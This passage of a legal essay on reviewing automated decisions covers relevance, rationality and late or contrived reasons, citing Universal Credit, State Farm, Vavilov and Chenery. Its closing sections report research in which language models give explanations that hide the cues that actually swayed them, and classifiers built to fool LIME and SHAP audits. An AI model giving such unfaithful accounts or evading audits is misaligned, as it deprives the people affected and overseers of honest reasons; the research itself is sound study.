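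Nobody can detect this kind of bias from a single decision. A reviewer would need error rates for each group, so someone would have to record which group each person belongs to, information that the designers kept out of the model. Sales points out that bias in an opaque system may stay hidden until the system has made a substantial number of decisions.

An input can be forbidden without being discriminatory. The 2024 lecture cites the *Venables* case, in which a Home Secretary wrongly took account of newspaper campaigns and public demands when setting the terms that two children convicted of murder would serve. A platform that fed the number of user complaints into its hate speech score would invite a similar objection. Complaints are a good reason to review a post but a poor reason to remove it, because an organised campaign can increase their number even though the post stays the same.

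It is much easier to prove that a required matter was never an input, because a reviewer can compare the legal rule with the list of inputs. Suppose the rules in Case B define monthly income by the work done in that month. The system records the date of each payment, but it may have no field for the period the payment covers. If so, it cannot have taken the required matter into account for any applicant, and changing the income limit would not fix that. If the statute does not mention the matter, the applicant's lawyer must show that it was "so obviously material" that the office had to consider it, which is harder.

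A classifier's threshold can also act as an inflexible policy. Both the £25 limit and the 0.80 threshold in Case A let an organisation avoid considering every item individually. The £25 limit applied to the cost of a cylinder, which nobody disputed, but the classifier's score is an estimate of what is in dispute. An organisation using the classifier therefore has more reason to listen to objections about the score than the ministry had to reconsider its £25 rule.

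An organisation can offer an appeal without considering the user's argument. A reviewer would want to know what share of appeals a person reads, whether that person sees the user's argument and can overrule the classifier's score, and how often they do overrule it. If the organisation handles an appeal by running the same classifier on the same post, it has not considered the user's argument, because the argument is not among the inputs.

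### What Meta changed

The Board's recommendations in the breast cancer case addressed several of these weaknesses. It asked Facebook to improve how it detects text on images, to tell users when automation had acted against them and which specific rule it had applied, and to let them appeal to a human in nudity cases. It also asked Facebook to regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals and to publish how many such removals human reviewers reversed.

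Meta made some of these changes. It rewrote Instagram's guidelines to mention breast cancer awareness, and in July 2021 it improved its detection of breast cancer context. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025), over thirty days in early 2023 the improved detection sent human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the system would previously have removed. By the end of 2022, Meta had also finished introducing messages worldwide that tell users whether human or automated review led to a removal (Meta, 2023).

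Meta did less about appeals and audits. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025), Meta declined to guarantee human review of nudity appeals, saying that reviewers already handled most of them except when capacity was short. The Board also considers that Meta never addressed the audit. In October and November 2024, Meta wrongly removed fifteen more breast cancer posts, which it restored only after the Board raised them. These posts clearly fell within the exception, so they show that the appeals process missed them, but they don't prove that the improved classifier failed, because the Board does not say how many of the removals were automatic.

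Meta now lets users add context to appeals about slurs, and in 2025 it was still assessing whether to give higher priority to those that cite an exception. Doing so would bring Meta closer to Lord Reid's standard, since a user who cites an exception nearly always has something new to say.

### How well judicial review suits automated decisions

Lord Sales thinks judges already have many of the tools they need to review public bodies' use of AI. Judges have dealt with statistical and technical evidence before, and a well-built system can leave a better record than a busy official. He also values consistency, which software can provide across far more decisions than any person could compare. He is more doubtful about using AI to exercise powers that call for case-by-case judgment or frequent exceptions. The rule against fettering discretion may mean that an authority can use AI only as an aid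 in those cases, for example to flag files for an official to read. The official would have to exercise real oversight, have the authority and competence to change the result, and consider all the relevant data.

Sales sees more serious difficulties in court procedure. Judges in these cases ordinarily hear no witnesses and order no disclosure of documents, and a claimant must start promptly, within three months at most. Someone challenging a classifier may need its code, an expert to explain it and a chance to question the authority's own expert. He would have courts extend time limits more readily and make public bodies explain their systems before a claim begins. He also expects that judges may have to design orders that give an authority time to repair a generally effective system rather than scrap it.

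Systemic errors are harder still, and Lord Sales is cautious about asking judges to review whole systems. He cites a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that courts are not well equipped to use statistics to decide whether a policy carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness. This is a problem for the relevance test, because error rates are often the only way to show that a model fails to apply an exception or relies on a proxy. Once there are signs of a systemic problem, he would make the authority explain, beyond the individual case, how its system operates and what results it produces.

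In the earlier lecture, Sales went further, suggesting that if an authority cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and order a human official to retake it. The 2025 lecture leaves this out and discusses shifting the burden of explanation and, in suitable cases, drawing adverse inferences. The presumption would be a real change, since Lord Greene started from the position that the challenger must prove illegality. It still seems the better rule where the authority chose a system it cannot explain, because otherwise the claimant must prove that the model left something out when even its owner does not know what it used.

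The 2024 lecture also contains a more modest proposal that could prevent some errors. Where an authority invites people to comment before it decides, fairness may require it to give them the gist of the factors against them. In Case B, the applicant could then explain the two payment dates before the office refused her claim.

### The relevance test in Case A

The platform's rule depends on the user's purpose, but the classifier's score of 0.83 measures how closely her post resembles posts that people labelled as hate speech. The platform can legitimately consider resemblance, and a high score is a good reason to look at the post. But a post that condemns a slur has to contain it, so it will resemble the posts it condemns. If the platform were a public body, it would have to show that it had considered her purpose at some stage of its process.

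The platform might reply that the classifier processed every word, including the sentence in which she rejects the slur. If an engineer deletes that sentence and the score stays at 0.83, the sentence had no effect on the result. If the score rises to 0.95, the platform can fairly say that the sentence counted in her favour. But that would not be enough, because under the platform's own rule a post that quotes a slur to condemn it stays up, however strongly the rest of the post resembles hate speech.

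A large language model could do better if the platform gave it the rule with its exception, the post and the user's appeal, because its inputs would then include every required matter. Platforms are already adopting such models. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, reports that language models have replaced half of the company's human review requests. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes its newer systems as better at context and slang, and says people remain in charge of the most complex and high-impact decisions. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls the change promising but warns that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. People often condemn a slur sarcastically, so a reviewer should ask for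 the new system's error rate on those posts.

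## Whether the reasons are rational and support the outcome

A decision-maker can consider everything the law requires and still draw a conclusion that does not follow. *Rationality* requires that the reasoning contain no serious logical gap and that the facts found can support the choice. *Fit with the outcome* requires that the stated reasons, if true, lead to the decision taken. Sometimes the mismatch is plain, as in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case in the section on the GDPR, where a customer refused for poor credit received a score that showed good credit. More often, the reasons look sensible and the problem appears only when someone sets out the steps.

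### The American test: from facts to choice

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in protection that works without any action by the occupant, either airbags or automatic seatbelts attached to the door. The department's road safety agency, NHTSA, expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent, mostly a type that owners could detach and leave off. NHTSA decided that it could no longer predict enough safety benefit to justify a cost of about $1 billion, and it withdrew the whole requirement. Insurers challenged the withdrawal.

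The court said that judges may not substitute their own judgment for an agency's. But the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It will normally fail this test in any of four situations:

1. It relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
2. It entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem.
3. Its explanation contradicts the evidence it had.
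4. Its explanation is too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had not justified its decision on airbags. The agency had found that people would unhook detachable belts, but this supported only the much narrower choice of stopping carmakers from relying on those belts. The finding had no bearing on airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective, and the agency had not discussed requiring airbags alone.

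The justices split five to four on seatbelts. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars with automatic belts would not start with the belt undone, and because their buyers were unusual. The majority left that judgment to the agency, but objected that it had overlooked inertia. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. Between 20 and 50 per cent of motorists wore belts some of the time, so there was reason to expect many of them to wear automatic belts more often. The majority said an agency may act on uncertain evidence, but can't simply recite "substantial uncertainty" as its justification. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four, thought the explanation adequate, though "by no means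 a model". Both groups applied the same test to the same record, so the test evidently leaves a good deal to the judge.

In *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, Pierce (2026) calls this a demanding version of a duty that courts have applied for over a century. Bolinder (2026) insists that judges should first establish what power the statute gave the agency and whether the agency stayed within it, and only then ask whether its explanation is rational, an order that matters in Case B.

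### The Canadian test: reasons that add up

Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 and grew up believing he was Canadian. His parents were Russian spies living under false names. Nearly everyone born in Canada is a citizen, but the law makes an exception for children of diplomats, consular officers and any "other representative or employee in Canada" of a foreign government. In 2014 the Registrar of Citizenship decided that Vavilov's parents had been such employees and cancelled his citizenship certificate.

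In *Canada c. Vavilov* (2019), the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Registrar's decision was unreasonable, although her conclusion followed from her premises. She reasoned that spies work for a foreign government, that the exception covers the children of people who do, and that Vavilov was the child of spies. The majority held that she could not reasonably read the exception to cover parents who had no diplomatic privileges and immunities.

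The majority used the case to restate how Canadian courts review decisions. Courts usually ask whether an official's decision was reasonable. They rarely ask whether it was correct, as Daly also highlights in *The Scope and Meaning of Reasonableness Review After Vavilov*. To assess reasonableness, they start with the official's own reasons, which must be internally coherent. Reasons can fail this test if they rely on circular reasoning, false dilemmas, unfounded generalisations or absurd premises. A judge must be satisfied that the reasoning "adds up", but should not hunt line by line for small errors.

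Coherent reasons must also be justified in light of the law and the facts, including the evidence, the person's main arguments and the organisation's past practice. An official need not answer every argument, but ignoring a central one suggests that the official did not consider the person's case. Mondaq's *Reasonableness Prevails But It's Starting to Look Like Correctness*, a note on the later *Mason* case, advises tribunals to address every relevant argument expressly. This is safer than doing only the minimum required by *Vavilov*, and software that drafts letters makes it easy, provided someone has considered the arguments.

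The reasons must also reflect what is at stake for the person. If a decision has particularly harsh consequences, for example for someone's livelihood, the official must explain why the decision best reflects what the legislature intended. In Lord Brown's approach in *Porter*, by contrast, the amount of detail depended on the issues and not on the importance of the decision. A Canadian benefits office that refuses someone her main source of income would have to show that it had considered how this would affect her.

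A defensible outcome does not make up for defective reasons. The Canadian majority said that a court should not ordinarily supply its own justification for a decision that the official justified badly, and the U.S. Supreme Court took the same position on NHTSA's omissions.

### How English review differs

English judges call this ground of challenge irrationality or unreasonableness, and trace it to the *Wednesbury* case. Under a 2018 judgment on legal aid fees, a court may ask whether the outcome falls outside the range of reasonable decisions. It may also ask whether the reasoning contains a demonstrable flaw, such as an important step with no evidence behind it or a serious logical or methodological error.

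The part of the English test about reasoning is close to the American and Canadian tests. A court can apply the part about outcomes even when the decision-maker gave no reasons, which is useful because England has no general duty to give them. But the threshold is very high. In Canada, a challenger can win because the reasons omit an essential step, even if a better-reasoned decision might have reached the same result. An English challenger who could show only a missing step would do better to argue that the reasons were inadequate under *Porter*.

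### Two paydays in one month

The Court of Appeal has already applied the English test to an automated benefit calculation, in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). Universal Credit is a British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. A computer recalculates each award every month, over an assessment period that starts on the day of the month when the person first claimed. It takes wage figures from the reports that employers send to the tax authority. For claimants with children or a limited capability for work, it disregards an initial amount of wages, called the work allowance, and deducts 63 per cent of the rest from the maximum award.

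Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with a young daughter, earned £472 a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month, and her assessment period began on the last day of the month. When the last day fell on a weekend or bank holiday, her wages were paid early, in the previous period, which already contained a payday. The computer counted two wages in that period and none in the next.

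One might expect the two months to balance out, but they do not, because a claimant with no wages in a period has nothing to set the allowance against. Write *w* for the monthly wage and *A* for the allowance, with *w* larger than *A*. Over two ordinary months, the computer deducts

2 × 0.63 × (*w* − *A*).

When both wages fall in one period, it deducts

0.63 × (2*w* − *A*).

The second figure is larger by 0.63 × *A*, whatever the wage. In 2018 Ms Johnson's allowance was £192, so each shifted payday cost her about £121. Someone with her dates had four periods without wages that year and so lost about £484. Ms Johnson put her own loss at £500 a year.

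The awards also varied widely from month to month. Claire Woods, who worked for a county council, received £64 in one month and well over £1,000 in four others. She hesitated over a promotion because receiving two of the higher wage payments in one period would have left her with no award. Because the health service pays on the last working day of the month, she also gave up her plan to become an occupational therapist and took jobs at a livestock auction and a café. Erin Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent. The government had designed the benefit to encourage work and monthly budgeting.

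Ms Johnson, Ms Woods, Ms Barrett and a fourth single mother, Katie Stewart, won their first hearing in 2019 on the wording of the regulations. Under these, earnings "in respect of" a period were "to be based on" the amounts received in that period. The judges thought this wording allowed an adjustment when a wage plainly belonged to another month.

The Court of Appeal disagreed, "with some reluctance". Lady Justice Rose, who gave the main judgment, pointed out that the same rule had to cover salespeople who earn a commission over six months and builders who take payment in advance. The drafters had also wanted a calculation that a computer could perform without an official having to decide which month each payment belonged to. The computer had therefore applied the regulations correctly.

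The women won anyway, because the court held that it was irrational to leave the regulations without an exception for this problem. The government's lawyer accepted that the effect on them was arbitrary and that no policy reason required it, but he argued that other factors outweighed the case for a solution.

One argument was that a large benefit system needs simple rules, which always produce some hard cases. Rose agreed in general, but the regulations already contained many detailed exceptions, and she saw no reason why drafters could not write a narrow one for monthly salaries that arrive early. She did not accept that the difficulty of helping other people with irregular earnings was a reason not to do so.

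The government's other main argument was about automation. The computer system had already cost £1.3 billion. One official said that solving the problem would mean rebuilding the calculator for at least £7.35 million, and another put the cost at hundreds of millions. Correcting an award by hand would take about an hour and a half. Rose did not accept that programmers could not make the computer recognise two roughly equal wages around a predictable date. Weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead. In 2012, officials had told a minister that the system might be able to flag large changes in earnings, and the department had since amended the regulations many times without "fatally upsetting the computer". Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* describes the double counting as an arbitrary consequence of the system's design.

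The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants. All three judges held that no reasonable minister would have left it unsolved, but they let the department choose the solution. The House of Commons' *Universal Credit* (2020) records that a minister announced three days later that the government would not appeal.

### Judging the rule as well as the decision

Ms Johnson could not have won by challenging a single month's award. The figures were accurate, the regulations required the computer to use them, and the arithmetic was correct. The defect appeared only when the judges examined how the rule worked over many months and asked whom it affected, how often, what purpose it served and what it would cost to fix. Even a perfectly clear letter about each award would not have revealed it.

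A rule is not irrational just because it treats some people badly. Lord Justice Underhill, who agreed with Rose, stressed that workable systems need rules that ignore some individual differences, and he thought the case depended on very particular circumstances. The early paydays were common and predictable. They did serious harm that claimants could not avoid, and preventing it would not have undermined the scheme.

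The 2018 legal aid judgment shows when a rough rule can be acceptable. The government used the number of pages of evidence to estimate how complex a criminal case was, and it lowered the maximum number that counted towards lawyers' fees from 10,000 to 6,000. The judges accepted that a page count would underpay for some cases, because it would overpay for others and a reasonable overall balance was enough. Ms Johnson's losses weren't balanced in this way, because she never got the lost allowance back. The user in Case A isn't compensated either if the platform wrongly removes her post and wrongly leaves someone else's online.

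The defect in Case A would also be harder to prove than the one in *Johnson*. The four women in *Johnson* could prove it with a calendar and their payslips, whereas the user in Case A would need the platform's error rates. Judges who are wary of statistical challenges, as Lord Sales is, would therefore find it easier to review a badly designed rule engine than a badly trained classifier, even if the classifier does more damage.

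### Checking reasons against an outcome

The American, Canadian and English cases suggest a check that a reviewer, or the organisation itself, can carry out on any set of reasons:

1. List the facts that the reasons state.
2. Write out the governing rule, including its exceptions, from the statute or published policy.
3. Apply the rule to those facts without adding any that the reasons omit.
4. See whether the decision follows. If it does not, identify what is missing.
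5. If it does follow, check that the law allows this reading of the rule and that the evidence supports each fact.

The check evaluates the reasons as stated, so it cannot show whether they are the real ones, and a citation invented by a language model will pass until someone looks it up. Here the check is applied to the two hypothetical cases, assuming that both notices disclose everything the system used.

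| Step | Case A: removed post | Case B: refused benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | The post contains a slur and scored 0.83 for hate speech | Wages arrived on 1 March and 29 March and came to €1,800 |
| Governing rule | Remove hate speech, but allow a slur quoted to condemn it | Refuse if monthly income is above €1,400 |
| Application | Nothing stated about the exception | €1,800 is above €1,400 |
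| Does the decision follow? | No | Yes, if wages received in the period are monthly income |
| Can the premises stand? | Not reached | Not for someone who earns €900 a month |

In Case A, the reasons fail because they contain no finding on the exception. In *State Farm*'s terms, the platform has ignored an important aspect of the problem.

The platform can make its reasons look valid by changing the rule in step 2 to "we remove posts that score above 0.80", because the removal then follows from the rule. But that is the system's operating instruction. The platform's published rule is about hate speech, so the reviewer has to take the rule from the policy and not from the notice.

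The fuller notice suggested earlier fails at step 5 instead. The removal follows from the notice's finding that nothing in the post rejects the word, but that finding is false.

The weak point in Case B is the premise about what counts as a month's income. If the statute lets the office allocate wages to the month in which the applicant earned them, her monthly income is €900 and the refusal misapplies the law. Under Bolinder's order of questions, there is then no need to argue about rationality.

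If the statute does require the office to count wages when they arrive, the applicant has to challenge the rule itself, as Ms Johnson did. The premise is unreasonable as applied to her because it treats her as earning twice her actual €900 a month on the basis of a date her employer chose. To overturn the rule in an English court, she would also need to show that this happens regularly to people in her position, that it serves no purpose of the scheme and that the office could prevent it. One early payment to one applicant might count as a hard case, but the same refusal every time a holiday moves payday would be much harder to defend.

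### Can a score be a reason?

"The score exceeded the threshold" explains the removal in Case A without justifying it, because the score measures only how closely the post resembles posts that people labelled as hate speech. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues more broadly that good performance does not establish a right to decide. People also want to see how a decision connects to facts and to rules they recognise, and he thinks even accurate decisions look arbitrary when they cannot see this.

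A good reply is that the law relies on generalisations all the time. A minimum age of 18 treats everyone aged 17 as unready, although some are ready, and the judges accepted page counts as a stand-in for the difficulty of a case. Under *State Farm*, an agency may act on probabilities if it explains them. If a platform has tested its classifier and found that 83 of every 100 posts with this score break the rule, the score is evidence about the post. It may be better evidence than a tired moderator's unstated hunch, which the law would accept once it was written up as a reason. On this view, a validated statistical rule is itself a reason, and the justification consists of the validation results and the argument for the threshold.

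Where individual explanations are not feasible, Abiri would accept published principles for the system as a whole, together with a predictable way to have a decision reconsidered. He does not require an organisation to be able to analyse every output in detail. He also cites work by Coglianese and Lehr on when agencies' use of machine learning can be compatible with giving reasons.

The reply succeeds when the governing rule is about probability. Suppose a statute lets a benefits office choose which claims to inspect based on their risk of error. A validated risk score is then close to the statutory criterion, and "your claim was in the highest-risk group" is a relevant reason for an inspection. It would not be a reason to stop the benefit, because entitlement depends on whether this claimant meets the conditions, not on how many similar claimants fail to.

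Even where a rule allows some reliance on probability, the organisation must have validated the score on cases like the one being decided. Suppose 1,000 posts score 0.83 and 830 of them break the rule, so the score is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole. Among them are 100 posts that, like the user's, put the slur in quotation marks, and only 10 of those break the rule. For posts like the user's, the score therefore greatly overstates the probability of a violation.

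Under the platform's own threshold, her post would stay up. The threshold of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 that a post breaks the rule, but for posts with the slur in quotation marks, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11 to 1. The Supreme Court of Canada would call applying the general figure to her post anyway an unfounded generalisation.

A score can support a finding, and in a narrow set of decisions it can be most of the reason. But if the rule requires a finding about the particular case, a score cannot replace it, and the score gives weaker support once the person points to a feature that the validation did not cover. Using a score for a first, quickly reversible removal is easier to defend than using the same score to reject an appeal.

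### Treating like cases alike

A decision that looks rational on its own can look arbitrary when compared with another. In *Vavilov*, the majority said that people may expect an authority to generally treat like cases alike, and results not to depend merely on which official decides their case. Officials are not bound by earlier decisions as courts are, but an official who departs from an established practice must explain why. *State Farm* similarly requires an agency that changes course to give a reasoned analysis.

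A rule engine can fall short of this requirement even though it gives the same answer to the same inputs every time. The legal question is whether people are alike in the ways that matter, and a program may distinguish them by something that does not. Ms Woods had a sister on Universal Credit whose assessment period began on the 15th and who never had the problem. The computer applied its rule consistently to both sisters, but it treated them differently because they had claimed on different days of the month.

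Retraining a classifier raises a further problem. A post that scored 0.78 in the old version may score 0.83 in the new one, so the platform removes a post in June that it allowed in May, although neither the post nor the written rule has changed. A public authority in Canada would have to explain such a change if it departed from an established practice. The authority could explain the different score by saying that it had updated the model, but it would also need to say why the new treatment is better.

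Large language models can give different answers to the same case on the same day, because the software usually picks at random among the likely next words. A setting called *temperature* controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the software should always choose the most probable word. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme tested whether setting it to zero makes legal answers stable. They prepared 500 questions from real cases, each with the facts, both parties' arguments and a question about who should win, and asked models each one repeatedly. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes gave different answers to the same question. Those models are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current ones, but an organisation can easily run the same test on the model it uses.

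Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab described one cause of varying answers to the same request in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Servers process requests in batches, and batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. Batch size can change the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers, and a tiny difference in the total can change which word is chosen. When the researchers sent one model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero, they got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations to remove the effect of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

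Human officials also disagree with each other, and the Supreme Court of Canada tolerates this, quoting an earlier description of disagreement as "the price to pay" for officials' freedom and independence. That defence does not apply when one language model gives two answers to the same case. Officials who disagree have each made a judgment they can defend, but the model has no independence to protect, and its answer may have depended on how busy the server was.

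An organisation could run the model several times and take the majority answer. Suppose the model would remove a certain post on 70 per cent of independent runs. With single runs, the chance that two users who post the same text get different results is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent. With a majority of five runs, the chance of removal rises to about 84 per cent and the chance of different results falls to about 27 per cent. That is still a lot of unequal treatment, and the vote has made removal more likely without showing that removal is right. A split vote is more useful as a signal that the case is difficult and that a person should decide it.

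The organisation could instead use the engineering fix to make the model's answer fully repeatable. Identical posts would then get identical results, which the law of like cases requires. But if the model was close to evenly divided between two poorly supported answers, the fix only makes one of them permanent, and a slightly reworded post might still get the other. The platform would still need a reason for the removal that passes the five-step check.

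## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Reasons can be clear, relevant and rational without being the real reasons for the decision. A housing officer who dislikes an applicant can search the rules for a valid ground of refusal and explain it well. Her letter would pass the five-step check because the ground is sound. The applicant still has a complaint, because the officer looked for the ground only after deciding to refuse.

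Courts rely mainly on the rule that a decision must be judged on the grounds the decision-maker relied on when making it. They seldom try to discover what an official privately thought.

### The American rule on late reasons

The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought preferred shares during its reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. It said that earlier court rulings on managers' duties required this. The Supreme Court found that they did not. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order by citing its experience of reorganisations, but the Court would not consider a ground that the Commission had not used.

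The Commission reconsidered, relied on its experience this time and ruled against the managers again, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947. An agency can therefore reach the same result for new reasons if it decides again. Lawfare's statement that the doctrine gives an agency "only one bite at the apple" is true of a single decision.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the difference between elaborating on a reason and adding one in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the department's acting head, ended DACA, a programme that let people who had been brought to the country as children work and protected them from deportation. Her only reason was that the programme was unlawful. A district court found her explanation inadequate and invited a fuller one. Nine months after the original decision, her successor,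 Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memorandum, adding that the programme was at least legally doubtful and that there were policy reasons to end it, such as a preference for deciding case by case.

Nielsen could have made a new decision for new reasons, following whatever procedure that required, but she chose to leave Duke's decision in place and explain it. The majority therefore held that she could elaborate on Duke's reason but not add new ones. Even "legally doubtful" counted as a new reason, because an agency may choose to tolerate a legal doubt, whereas a finding of illegality presumably forces it to act.

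The government called demanding a new decision a useless formality. The majority replied that a new decision lets the public respond to the new reasons in good time, gives people more confidence that the reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit, and spares challengers from having to respond to reasons that keep changing. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting on this point, thought the rule restricted only what an agency's lawyers could argue in court. The majority answered that reasons given too late are a problem whether they come from the agency or its lawyers.

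### Contrived reasons

An official can satisfy a timing rule by preparing a false reason in advance. This was the problem in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in elections. The majority accepted that he could reasonably have chosen to ask the question.

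But the evidence, including more than 12,000 pages of internal papers, did not match his account. He had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign of interest in voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted it and saw the task as finding "the best rationale". Staff approached two other offices that had nothing to do with the Act. The Justice Department showed interest only after the Secretary contacted the Attorney General himself, and Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to its letter. The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. The Court concluded that the only stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back.

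The ruling is narrow, because an official may still arrive with a policy preference, look for support and have unstated political motives alongside the stated reason. Judges normally look into an official's thinking only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. He feared that every opponent of a policy would now allege pretext. That seems unlikely in ordinary cases, if only because few challengers will see 12,000 pages of internal papers, and a benefits applicant may see little more than her own file.

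### The English limits

English courts allow more flexibility. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a council told a man who had moved his family from Greece to London that they were intentionally homeless, which greatly reduced its duties to them. When he challenged the decision, a housing officer swore a statement giving quite different reasons from those in the letter. The Court of Appeal refused to rely on the statement and quashed the decision. Hutchison LJ said that late evidence should generally serve for "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". An authority may correct a typing error or clarify a badly worded sentence. If it could replace its reasons entirely, officials would become careless, and people would bring cases against reasons that the authority later dropped.

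*R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001) turned this into a list of checks. Where a statute requires reasons as part of the notice of a decision, a court will accept later ones only in exceptional circumstances, if at all. In other cases, Stanley Burnton J would ask whether the new reasons are consistent with the old, and whether they were clearly the reasons of the whole committee at the time. He would also consider the risk that someone composed them afterwards to support the outcome, how long they took to appear, and what prompted them. Reasons an official writes after receiving a claim form deserve more suspicion than reasons given in reply to an enquiry.

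### Why AI strains the rule

The timing rule is a rough test of honesty because an official who writes her reasons before anyone objects has less motive to tailor them, and inventing better ones takes effort. A language model removes most of that effort because it can write a fluent justification for almost any outcome before the notice goes out, so reasons given on time can still be a rationalisation.

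Classifiers create the opposite problem, because they leave no reasoning to elaborate on. Suppose that the platform in Case A were a public body, and that after the user sues, a moderator reads her post for the first time and swears that the condemnation looked ironic. Under *Regents* this is a new reason, and under *Nash* the platform could not show that it was the original one, because the post was removed only for scoring 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80. The platform could use the moderator's view to support a new decision to remove the post, but not to defend the original decision.

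Software is easier to examine than an official such as the Secretary of Commerce. Judges avoid questioning officials partly because it intrudes on another branch of government, and rerunning a program intrudes much less. An expert can also change one input, compare the results and repeat this thousands of times, which is impossible with an official, although the results are difficult to interpret.

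### What a feature attribution measures

Engineers often explain a classifier's result with *feature attribution*, which assigns each part of the input a share of the score. LIME makes many copies of a post with random words missing, scores them all, and fits a simple formula that predicts the score based on which words remain. SHAP, a related method based on game theory, adds the parts of the input in every possible order and averages how much each part changes the score when added.

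In Case A, take the slur and the sentence rejecting it as the two parts. Suppose that the classifier gives these scores: 0.10 with neither part, 0.95 with only the slur, 0.05 with only the rejection, and 0.83 with both. The slur's share is its average effect over the two possible orders:

½ × [(0.95 − 0.10) + (0.83 − 0.05)] = 0.815.

The rejection's share is

½ × [(0.05 − 0.10) + (0.83 − 0.95)] = −0.085.

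Together they make up the whole difference between 0.10 and 0.83. The calculation seems to leave no room for choice, but someone had to decide what it means for the slur to be absent. If the engineer replaces it with a mild insult instead of deleting it, the scores without the slur might be 0.50 alone and 0.40 with the rejection. The slur's share then falls to

½ × [(0.95 − 0.50) + (0.83 − 0.40)] = 0.44.

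Both calculations use the same post and classifier, and both figures are correct, but they compare the post with different alternatives. A platform could play down the role of a single word by choosing which alternative to compare the post with.

An organisation could also cheat, because the altered copies often look unlike real data. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided by race when given real criminal justice records and by a harmless feature when given what looked like an altered copy. The explanations could then point to the harmless feature, although race decided every real case. This worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

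Even an accurate attribution explains a decision but does not justify it. It can help a court test a claim that the platform took the user's condemnation into account, but a share of −0.085 is not a finding that the exception does not apply.

### How a language model produces its rationale

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, each based on the text so far. If an office asks for a verdict followed by an explanation, the model writes the explanation after the verdict, so the text of the explanation cannot have caused the verdict, however convincing it is.

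The office can ask the model to write its reasoning before its verdict, an approach called *chain of thought*. The verdict can then depend on that reasoning, but it can also depend on anything else in the model's input, including details left out of the reasoning. The question is therefore the explanation's *faithfulness*, or how accurately it reflects what produced the verdict.

Nobody can yet certify for a court that an AI system's stated reasons are its real ones. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is optimistic about AI in government. He thinks agencies could adopt record-keeping and audits now, but he calls reliable verification of an AI system's reasoning a more speculative possibility. Experiments since 2023 support this caution.

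Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted irrelevant cues in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some tests, the right answer in the worked examples before each question was always "(A)", and in others the user suggested an answer. The models chose the cued answer more often. The user's suggestion had the largest effect, cutting GPT-3.5's accuracy by 36 percentage points across 13 sets of tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue, while the rest argued for the wrong answer on its supposed merits.

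By 2025, models that write out long reasoning before answering were better at disclosing what had influenced their answers, but they still usually didn't. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned using it in its reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

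Those figures come from tests with planted hints, so they probably overstate the problem in everyday use. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. A model that argues for "yes" both times must have distorted its reasoning at least once. They found such patterns in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

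In 2025, another team at Anthropic traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, an explanation it had presumably learned from human text. Although the answer was right, the explanation didn't describe the method the model had used. In a benefits office, the equivalent would be a correct decision with false reasons.

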